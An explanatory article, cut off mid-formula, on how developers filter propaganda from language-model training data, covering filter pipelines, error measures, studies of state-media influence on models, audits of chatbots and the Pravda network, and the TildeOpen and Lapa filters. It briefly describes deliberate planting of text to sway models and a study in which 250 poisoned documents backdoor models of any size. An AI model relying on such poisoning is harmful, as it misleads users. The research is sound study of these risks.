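# Who decides what counts as propaganda in AI training data

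## What a training-data filter does

A training-data filter is the procedure a language model's developer uses to decide which documents the model learns from. Filters mostly remove spam, pornography and repeated text. Some developers now also remove text they judge to be propaganda, and it is often unclear who made that judgement, on what grounds, and whether outsiders can check it.

Suppose a company has collected several billion web pages to train a model, and one of them is a Russian-language article about the war in Ukraine. A classifier, a model that scores how well each document fits a category, gives the article 0.83 out of 1 for "propaganda". The company's cut-off is 0.8, so a script leaves the article out without anyone at the company reading it. The company doesn't tell the publisher, and people who use the finished model can't know that the article was ever considered. The article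 may have been a ministry press release under a reporter's name, or a sober account of a battle that used similar vocabulary. The scores are invented, but developers do filter on such grounds. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports dropping about 5% of the Russian documents from one model's training data, by topic rather than by score.

### Pretraining, the corpus and Common Crawl

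Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. A program feeds the model text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, many facts, and how people usually describe events. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

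The corpus is the text used for pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of it comes from web pages, and the rest is mostly academic papers and code.

Few developers gather all their web pages themselves. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and offers the archive for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. A Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

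Some selection happens before any developer's filter runs. Common Crawl's software favours pages near the well-linked core of the web, and it obeys the file site owners can use to refuse crawlers. Those refusals have political side effects. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, tracked state media (outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences) across English-language crawls. In late 2024 the number of pages from editorially independent public broadcasters fell several-fold, probably because those broadcasters had begun to opt out. The number from government-controlled outlets changed far less.

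### One document's way through the filter

Developers use much the same filtering steps, though in different orders, and *Olmo 3* gives document counts for most of them. Its filter started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, and many of those documents came from repeat visits to the same pages.

The filter first checks the article against a blocklist, a list of web domains whose pages the developer excludes entirely. If the newspaper's domain is on the list, the filter removes the article, whatever it contains. The Olmo 3 blocklist is meant for spam and adult sites, but a developer can add news outlets to the same list with almost no effort.

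The filter then applies crude quality rules, which check whether a document is too short or too long, has too many symbols, repeats itself or contains stock spam phrases. This stage usually includes a language check too. Olmo 3 keeps only English text, so this check would remove the Russian article regardless of what it says about the war. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only English and Chinese. Together, the blocklist, the quality rules and the language check cut the Olmo 3 pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents.

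Removing duplicates reduced the total to 9.7 billion. The software deletes exact copies first, then near copies, such as one text on several sites with different headers and footers, and keeps the most recently crawled version. This affects how often widely reprinted text appears in the training data. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a pair of large public corpora built from Common Crawl. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Removing them across the whole collection would leave 58 million, so a technical setting can halve the number of state-media articles without anyone deciding how much state media to include.

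The remaining pages go to one or more classifiers. A classifier learns a category from what its labelled examples have in common. For the Olmo 3 quality classifier, the "good" examples were collections of chatbot conversations, instructions and plain-language explanations, and the "bad" examples were a sample of web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles the good examples, not that it is accurate.

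Classifiers for a particular subject work in the same way. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to remove text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Only documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list go to the classifier. More than 91% of documents skip it, which helps keep filtering below 1% of the computing used for training. The classifier learned from 198,184 examples, some labelled by experts and some by a language model. A propaganda filter could use the same design, but its labels would be harder to produce, because biologists can mostly agree on whether a passage concerns virology, while there is no comparable body of experts on what counts as propaganda.

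Someone has to choose the cut-off score at which documents are removed. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents from a late portion of the training data, but letting the classifier clear some of them reduced this to 4.96%. Stricter filtering also leaves less to train on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that "every filtering decision trades corpus quality against token volume." It describes score cut-offs for general English and science pages, but no classifier for mathematics.

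The last step is to keep or drop the document, but a kept document may still not be used to train the model. The Olmo 3 team sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics, including politics, and 20 quality grades, then chose how much to take from each group. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix.

### Counting the mistakes

Three measures describe how well a filter works. For example, a set of 100 documents might contain 10 that are propaganda by the developer's own definition and 90 that are acceptable, and the filter might flag 17 of the 100 for removal.

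| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Acceptable (90) | 9 | 81 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the category (8 of 17, or 47%). Recall is the share of documents in the category that the filter flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable documents that the filter flags (9 of 90, or 10%).

All three numbers describe the same filter, but it would look much better if a developer published only the recall than if they published only the precision. Precision also depends on how common the category is. Li and colleagues found that state media make up about 1.0% of the Russian-language pages in FineWeb. State media and propaganda are different categories, but the figure gives a rough order of magnitude. If the same filter is run on 1,000 documents, of which only 10 are propaganda, it still catches 8 but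 now also flags 99 of the 990 acceptable ones. Precision drops to about 7%, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

There is little public evidence on how often real filters err on political text. The closest evidence concerns abusive and sexual language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four published filters over sentences from Common Crawl and asked two annotators to judge 500 of them. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The filters' general precision may differ from the implied 11.5%, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed and ran the classifiers at their default cut-offs, which a developer might change. Still, the result suggests that false positives are a practical problem.

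The two annotators agreed 85% of the time, but much of that could be chance, since both marked most sentences "keep". Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. In practice, people like these two, or a model imitating them, decide which documents count as propaganda, whereas the table above assumes that the 10 propaganda documents are already known.

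### How filtering differs from removing a post

A corpus filter resembles content moderation on social media in that both sort large amounts of text by rule and both make mistakes. But a platform's removals are easier to notice and reverse than a filter's. When a platform takes down a post, the author can usually find out, followers may notice, and the platform can put it back the same afternoon.

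Anyone can still read a filtered article on the newspaper's site, so in that respect filtering is milder than taking the article down. But the developer does not tell the author that the article was filtered out, and with billions of pages could hardly notify authors one at a time. People who read the model's answers don't see that anything is missing either, because an answer about the war is just as fluent without the article in the corpus.

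A removed post is missing from one place, whereas filtering the training data can affect every answer the model later gives any user on that subject. Losing a single article will almost never change an answer, but losing most articles of a certain kind might. Filters select documents by kind, so one cut-off or one blocked domain can remove thousands at once.

Fully reversing the decision means training the model again. *Olmo 3* reports that developing the base model, the stage that uses the corpus, took over 90% of the project's computing. A developer can instead restore the text for the next model, or train the existing one a little further on it. Further training takes less computing than starting again, but it doesn't produce the same model as training on the full corpus from the start. If the developer has published the model for download, old copies stay in use whichever option the developer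 chooses.

Outsiders could at least look for mistakes if they had the corpus before and after filtering. Google released its C4 corpus in both forms, and the Olmo 3 team publishes its training mix. But Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that most developers no longer disclose their filtering scripts or results. The report on Google's Gemma models covers filtering in one short paragraph about removing "harmful or low-quality content".

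### Training and retrieval

Many news stories about chatbots and propaganda have little to do with the training corpus. A modern chatbot often searches the web while it answers and gives the model the pages it finds along with the user's question, a process called retrieval. Filtering the corpus doesn't control what retrieval finds online that day. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained without the dangerous biology, could still use it when a search tool supplied it. Similarly, when Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly with articles in English, which are mainly for foreign readers.

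The best-known dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Some observers concluded that Russia was "grooming" language models by planting text for them to learn from.

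*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested that idea with 13 prompts on four chatbots, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network's sites. Nearly all of those citations followed narrow questions on details that mainstream outlets had not covered, which suggests thin search results rather than poisoned training data. NewsGuard's figure of 33% was higher partly because most of its questions were obscure. The later study also criticized NewsGuard for counting answers in which the chatbot flagged a claim as disinformation.

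The later audit was small and took place on a single day in April 2025. It also observed chatbots from the outside, where learned and retrieved material are hard to tell apart. A cleaner test would compare the same model with search on and off. Until someone shows that the problem persists with search off, a chatbot's citation of a propaganda site is a reason to check its search results first, and only weak evidence that the training data needs filtering.

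### Who can shape the decision

The developer makes the final decision on what goes into the corpus, but several other parties can determine whether an article is included before the developer has looked at anything.

- The developer chooses the sources, defines the categories and sets the cut-offs.
- A dataset curator filters a public corpus that others then build on; *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model whose data had already been through its providers' quality and safety filters.
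- A rating company or research group grades news outlets, and a developer can turn the grades into a blocklist.
- A government can ban an outlet, as the European Union has done with several Russian state-controlled ones since 2022, and can also fund or forbid what people publish in the first place.
- Annotators label the example documents, so a classifier inherits their judgement along with their blind spots.

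## Deciding whether propaganda in the corpus is a problem

A filter removes usable text and misclassifies some pages, so the developer first needs evidence that propaganda in the corpus makes the finished model worse. That means measuring how much propaganda the corpus contains and testing whether a model trained on it answers questions differently. Finding some propaganda isn't enough, because billions of web pages contain a little of almost everything, and a model trained on a false article may learn only that some people make the claim.

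The most thorough evidence concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. They avoid the word "propaganda" because people often use it to discredit media they oppose.

### How much Chinese state text a corpus contains

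The team started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus built from Common Crawl. A program split each document into five-word sequences and scored how far two documents' sequences overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A score of 0.2 counted as a match. This low threshold allows for the menus and advertisements on web pages, and people who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

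About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. According to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, the rate reaches 24% among documents that mention plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather match at roughly the average rate. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's domain by about 41 to 1.

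Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were on other sites, which had presumably reprinted or quoted the text, so a blocklist of state outlets would miss most of it.

The 1.64% figure could overstate or understate the amount of propaganda. It includes any page that quotes a scripted article at length to criticize it. But Waight and colleagues think their count is too low, because the two collections cover only part of the Chinese state's influence on the press.

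OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the team looked for traces of state-coordinated articles in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish these articles from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it continued with something close to the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the general Chinese web. Models memorize only a small part of their training data, mainly text that recurs, so the commercial corpora very probably contained this wording many times. The test can't show how much of each corpus this wording made up, or whether it came from newspapers or from sites that copied them.

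### Whether the text changes a model's answers

The ideal experiment would train a large model twice, once with the state text and once without it. That was too expensive, so the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13b, a small Meta model whose original training included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and a third on general Chinese web text from which they had removed the state-coordinated documents. They saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 documents, trained it on English examples to answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. They then used GPT-4o to judge which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government, that version's or the original model's.

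After further training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 general web documents both answered yes, but a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

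All three kinds of text, including the general web text, moved the answers in the government's favour. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and only the extra shift from scripted news can be attributed to the scripts. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some characters with Chinese.

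The experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary training. The model was trained on the scripted articles last, and later text tends to have a stronger effect. The articles also had no other text mixed in, whereas in CulturaX only about one Chinese document in 61 matches. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a later Meta model, but says it doesn't know how closely either version resembles commercial training. A developer considering a filter would also want to know what changes when the text is removed from a full corpus, which none of the six studies tests.

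### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can question it in several languages. A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question, so Chinese state media should affect answers in Chinese more than answers in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, then asked nine research assistants, who didn't know which was which, to pick the more favourable answer. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

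Larger models showed a wider gap. With a language model as the judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT.

People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China, with or without scripts from the government. They also write under censorship, which removes criticism before crawlers can archive it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for the effects of censorship by comparing LLMs' answers in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with their answers in Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. The same sentence can be written in either, so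 translation can't explain a difference between the answers.

The researchers gave seven Western models "Tell me about..." prompts on censored keywords, political prisoners and other sensitive subjects, with ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, they asked about the Uyghurs, and ChatGPT's answer in Simplified characters described the Uyghurs' language and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters accused the Chinese government of genocide.

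Every model showed a difference on at least one measure, but the measures often gave conflicting results. One measure was a classifier the researchers had trained to recognize censored text. For questions in Chinese, it flagged more Simplified than Traditional answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and both Gemini models, but almost no Simplified answers and many Traditional ones from the two Claude models. It also flagged 13% of articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, which Chinese censors had not altered. Some models' answers differed for the ordinary nouns too, which suggests that culture or the amount of text in each script explains part of the gap.

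Ahmed and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese censorship rules, and found pages from 325 of them. This confirms that the text is available to developers, but it doesn't show how much of it any model learned from. Filtering can't fully correct for censorship, because removing state-written text from a corpus doesn't restore the text that the state deleted.

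Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China by studying 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They put about 134 questions per country to four commercial models, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, as ranked by Reporters Without Borders, the more the national-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. The result was much the same when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison. The trend disappeared on questions about the United States or China, so these languages don't simply produce more favourable answers about every government.

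This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some harmless, but argue that state influence on the training data best explains all of them together. It seems reasonable to conclude that an effect exists, but its size in any particular commercial model remains unknown.

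The team ran its main tests of commercial models between November 2023 and early 2025. It reports replicating the phrase-completion, Chinese–English and 37-country results on the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026.

### The Pravda network in the crawls

The scripted Chinese articles were written for Chinese readers, and their effect on models may be accidental, whereas the Pravda network's suspected "grooming" of models would be deliberate. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), the NewsGuard report that began the debate. The report quotes a pro-Kremlin propagandist who told a Moscow conference that such publishing could "change worldwide AI".

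Much less of it has reached the crawls. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would make up about one page in 50,000. They could still matter on narrow subjects that few other sites cover, where DFRLab expects them to do harm.

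The lab then tested whether a model had learned any propaganda from the crawls. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, the opening of an article to continue. The model produced the rest of a January 2023 article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, was about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

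The same method failed on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have seen each page too rarely to memorize it. The method also failed on articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media. Their sites load the article text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived article pages are empty. Press releases on the same sites load normally, and the model could recite one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

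None of these tests covers the Pravda network itself. The Llama model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's statement that this content will "almost certainly" skew future answers is therefore a forecast. The lab supports it with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that 250 planted documents can compromise a model of any size tested. That study used simple backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off what Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, calls "low-stakes behaviors". It did not test whether propaganda changes a model's account of events.

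Brandizzi, a researcher who has helped build a language model, reports a much larger count in his blog post *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found almost 2 million documents for 2024 alone. He then searched Nemotron, a corpus that NVIDIA has sorted by quality. The "high-quality" part held 21,998 pages from those domains, or 30 per million, and the "low-quality" part held 6,920, or 2 per million. Brandizzi concludes that quality filters may struggle to catch subtle propaganda.

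The count probably includes many pages unrelated to the network. It includes 879,992 documents for 2020, whereas DFRLab dates the English site's growth from 2023. About a third of the documents are in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ordinary newspapers with the same name could explain both shares, since *Ukrainska Pravda* is a well-known Ukrainian news site and *Pravda* is a Slovak daily. They could also explain the Nemotron result, because a quality classifier should give professionally edited news higher scores. By Brandizzi's own estimate, only 2.68% of the Common Crawl documents were "hardcore propaganda". If the same share held in Nemotron's high-quality part, about 590 of its 21,998 pages would be hardcore propaganda. Someone would need to check the domain list before using either figure to argue for a filter.

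### Why audits of chatbots disagree

Most of the figures that reach the news come from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots about false claims and count the bad answers. The results run from 5% to about 70%. NewsGuard's figure is 33%, and the 5% comes from a reply to it, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Both organizations also rate news sites, and critics dispute their ratings.

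Two other audits used different measures. NewsGuard asked Western and Chinese chatbots about pro-China falsehoods (Lin and Blachez, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, looked for state-aligned sources in chatbots' answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026).

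| Audit | Subject of the questions | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin-linked claims, some well known and some obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| AllSides, on the think tank's study | Global conflicts | State-aligned propaganda appearing in the answer | 57% |
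| Lin and Blachez | Pro-China false claims | Failing to debunk, which includes declining to answer | 24% (Western), 53% (Chinese) |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from differences in what counts as a bad answer. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim it says is false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation, but GDI still counted the answer as repeating the claim. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. By this measure, Mistral's rate is close to NewsGuard's 33%, and both models are far below 70%.

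The choice of topic matters as much. GDI deliberately picked topics that Kremlin-aligned sites had covered and mainstream outlets mostly hadn't. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, no chatbot cited a Pravda site when asked the three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. These audits show how chatbots handle hard cases, but most people's questions aren't like that, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda.

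The wording of prompts also affects test results. NewsGuard's prompts include some from a user who already believes the claim and others from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. At an event recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a researcher described a separate test in which chatbots cited more Russian propaganda each time the questions became more biased.

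Web search explains at least some of the rise in false answers. NewsGuard's average for false answers on news topics rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they began to search the web for current events. A chatbot that used to decline now answers from its search results, so it can give more false answers even if its training corpus hasn't changed.

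GDI also tried to fix the search results by blocking Claude from retrieving 191 listed sites, and compared 34 matched answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of them without the block and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The false claims may have reached Claude through unlisted sites or from its training.

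The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions, in three languages, about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The models had search turned off, according to the news site gentic.news. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's finished in the bottom third, so models differ in how they handle these narratives even without retrieval. A Claude model also scored the answers, though disinformation experts checked its scoring. The ranking cannot show that the corpus causes the differences, because developers also train models after pretraining to resist loaded questions.

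### What would justify a filter

The Chinese evidence is strong enough that a developer should measure state-coordinated text in its own corpus, language by language and subject by subject. It doesn't yet justify removing every match. That would take out almost a quarter of the documents about Central Committee plenums, and the model might then have less information about Chinese politics. In the Llama experiment, even general Chinese text without the state-coordinated documents made the answers more favourable, so a filter might not produce the answers the developer wants.

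The case is weaker for the Pravda network. Its pages are in Common Crawl, but nobody has yet shown that a model learned the network's claims from that data.

A developer with doubts can run the missing experiment by training two small models, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and asking both the same questions with search off. O'Brien and colleagues made this kind of comparison for dangerous biology. For propaganda, the questions should cover several governments, including Western ones, because Waight and colleagues expect any institution that publishes enough consistent text to have a similar effect. They found signs of this effect in a small study of official vaccination schedules. The developer should also check which factual questions the filtered model can no longer answer. If the two models give much the same answers about politics, the filter has removed text for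 no visible benefit.

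## Filters that developers have described

At least two developers have publicly described removing political propaganda from a training corpus: Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, and Lapa LLM, a volunteer project in Ukraine. Both filters target Russian propaganda. Anthropic has given more technical detail about a filter for text about weapons, and a developer could adapt its design to political text.

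### TildeOpen's two steps

Tilde trained TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, with EU support. In their March 2026 paper, Bergmanis and colleagues write that they know of no earlier case of filtering state propaganda out of training data.

The developers began with blocklists, which they applied to every language. These covered outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, the Pravda network, and other domains listed as sources of disinformation in public or in-house lists.

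The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus has 77.5 billion tokens of Russian. If the deleted documents were of average length, the team removed roughly 4 billion tokens, slightly more than the corpus has in Macedonian.

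### How topic clustering works

Tilde used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. It doesn't need labelled examples. One common version has five steps:

1. The developer chooses the number of topics, in this case 200.
2. The program assigns every word in every document to a random topic.
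3. It goes through the words one at a time and picks a new topic for each. It favours topics that already account for many other words in the same document, and topics in which that word is common across the collection.
4. It repeats the third step many times, until the assignments change little.
5. It lists the most typical words of each topic, and a person reads the lists and decides what each topic is about.

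For example, the word "front" could belong to a war topic or a weather topic. Suppose a document has 40 words in the war topic and 5 in the weather topic, and "front" makes up 1% of the war topic's words and 2% of the weather topic's. The program multiplies the two numbers for each topic, which gives 40 for war and 10 for weather, so it picks the war topic with 80% probability.

The method ignores word order, so it represents "Russian troops shelled the hospital" and "Russian troops did not shell the hospital" in almost the same way. A cluster therefore groups documents by subject and provides very little information about which side they take.

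People make the political decisions when they read the keywords. Tilde's description lists the four themes but not the keywords or the number of clusters the team deleted. It also doesn't explain how the team treated documents that mix topics, such as a family memoir with a chapter on the war.

### Does Tilde's defence hold up?

Bergmanis and colleagues describe blocking the banned outlets as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. This argument covers only part of the blocklist, since the paper cites no law that required Tilde to use the other lists of disinformation sources.

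The developers justify the topic filter by arguing that Russian law suppresses other views. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 extended the ban on "LGBT propaganda". Russian text on these subjects is therefore one-sided, whether or not Russian speakers agree with the state. A model trained on it could learn the state's position as if it were common opinion.

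This concern is reasonable, but it applies mainly to text published inside Russia after those laws took effect, and many archived pages predate them. People also write in Russian in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Israel, and exiled Russian journalists publish from abroad. Some Ukrainian news sites have Russian editions. For example, Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026), an article about Ukraine's planned national language model, is available in Ukrainian and Russian.

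A topic filter deletes an exiled reporter's account of the war along with the defence ministry's, because both use the same vocabulary. This removes some of the dissenting text that is scarce, according to the paper. The history theme is even broader and could cover articles about medieval trade or the siege of Leningrad. The model can still learn about these subjects from its training text in other languages.

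Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian. It says that media in the other languages can and do express a plurality of views, but it doesn't provide evidence for each language. The claim is doubtful for Turkish, which makes up 35.6 billion tokens of the corpus. Turkey has prosecuted many people for insulting its president, and Reporters Without Borders has for years ranked it near the bottom of its press-freedom index, not far above Russia. Serbia and Hungary have ranked much higher, but press-freedom groups have criticized both for letting government allies control much of the media. If legal pressure on the press justifies a topic filter, Tilde should have checked media in these languages by the same standard.

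The paper also cites the Pravda network and NewsGuard's chatbot audit as reasons to apply extra filtering to Russian text. But the network publishes in many languages, and the blocklist already covers it. The audit tested chatbots on the network's claims, so it is weak evidence for deleting ordinary Russian documents about history.

Nobody knows whether the filter changed the model's answers. The team didn't test for political bias, saying that suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages and that translated American ones would be unreliable. It also couldn't afford to train full-size comparison models. It acknowledges that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda, and that strict filtering may have removed "societal and cultural nuances" found in places such as forums. Outsiders can download TildeOpen and question it, but they have no unfiltered version to compare it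 with.

### Lapa and other national models

A Ukrainian team filtered a corpus for propaganda before Tilde's paper appeared. In *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, a November 2025 interview with dev.ua, Yuriy Paniv explains how about 15 volunteers built Lapa by further training Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

The team started with material from VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, in which specialists had labelled hostile narratives and supplied counterarguments. It used other language models to generate more examples. It then built a classifier that estimates how true or false a text is, ran it over the pretraining data, and removed the text it judged to be propaganda. The team also used the examples later in training to teach the model fact-based answers to questions about these narratives.

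Lapa's filter covers only a small part of the model's training data. The team added about 35 billion tokens to a model that, according to Paniv, Google had already trained on 6 trillion. The added text makes up about 0.6% of the total, and the Lapa team had no control over the rest.

Outsiders can check more of this filter than of Tilde's. Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* lists the project's downloadable corpora and several small scoring models, including "manipulative-score-model". A researcher could run that model on Ukrainian and Russian government statements to see whether it treats them alike. But neither the interview nor the release page gives a cut-off or an error rate. The release page states that tests on propaganda questions show that the filtering works, but it doesn't give any results.

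An outside audit raises doubts about that. Kamińska and Klynina (*Friend or Foe?*, 2026) tested Lapa, Gemma 3 and two other models built on Gemma 3 on ten disputed narratives about Ukraine, such as the claim that its government is a Nazi regime. For each narrative, they described two opposing positions and told the model to divide 100% between them. The table shows the average share each model gave to the position they consider factual, when they asked in Russian with a long analytical prompt.

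| Model | Main purpose | Share for the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | General use | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa also scored below the four-model average in the other languages, by 12 points in Ukrainian and 9.5 in English. The researchers call it a paradox that Lapa, a Ukrainian-oriented model, was the least resistant to Russian disinformation. But MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute developed for Ukrainian, did almost as well as Saiga, so the problem seems specific to Lapa.

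Lapa differs from Gemma in much more than the filter, so the audit doesn't show that the filter failed. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa may fall back on what Gemma had learned in Russian, but that can't fully explain a score 20 points below Gemma's. The percentages are also an imperfect measure. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian identity was much stronger, then gave that position only 35%.

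They think Saiga scored high because its Russian training text probably included journalism and scholarship that rebut these narratives. If so, deleting Russian documents about war and history could also remove the rebuttals and leave a model such as TildeOpen less able to recognize propaganda.

Ukraine's government is also developing a national model, Siaivo. According to Ekonomichna Pravda, the telecoms company Kyivstar is building and paying for it, while the digital ministry prepares the data and sets the ethical framework. Dev.ua reports that more than 50 partners, including media, universities and libraries, have contributed texts at the ministry's invitation. Choosing contributors shapes a corpus as much as deleting documents does. The ministry has promised to publish the full list of contributors once the model is running.

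*Kremlin Official Says Russian AI Must Carry State Ideology*, a report from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes an official's call to build the state's ideology into Russian AI systems. A developer could do that by filtering the training data, by training the model further, or by giving it written instructions, so the official's statement isn't evidence of a particular filter.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

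A classifier can filter more selectively than topic clustering because it can learn to separate two documents on the same subject. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers built a classifier-based filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they gave written rules and asked to flag text that broke them. It scored 0.96 on a measure called F1. Running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model that they had trained on labelled examples. The small model scored 0.94.

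F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

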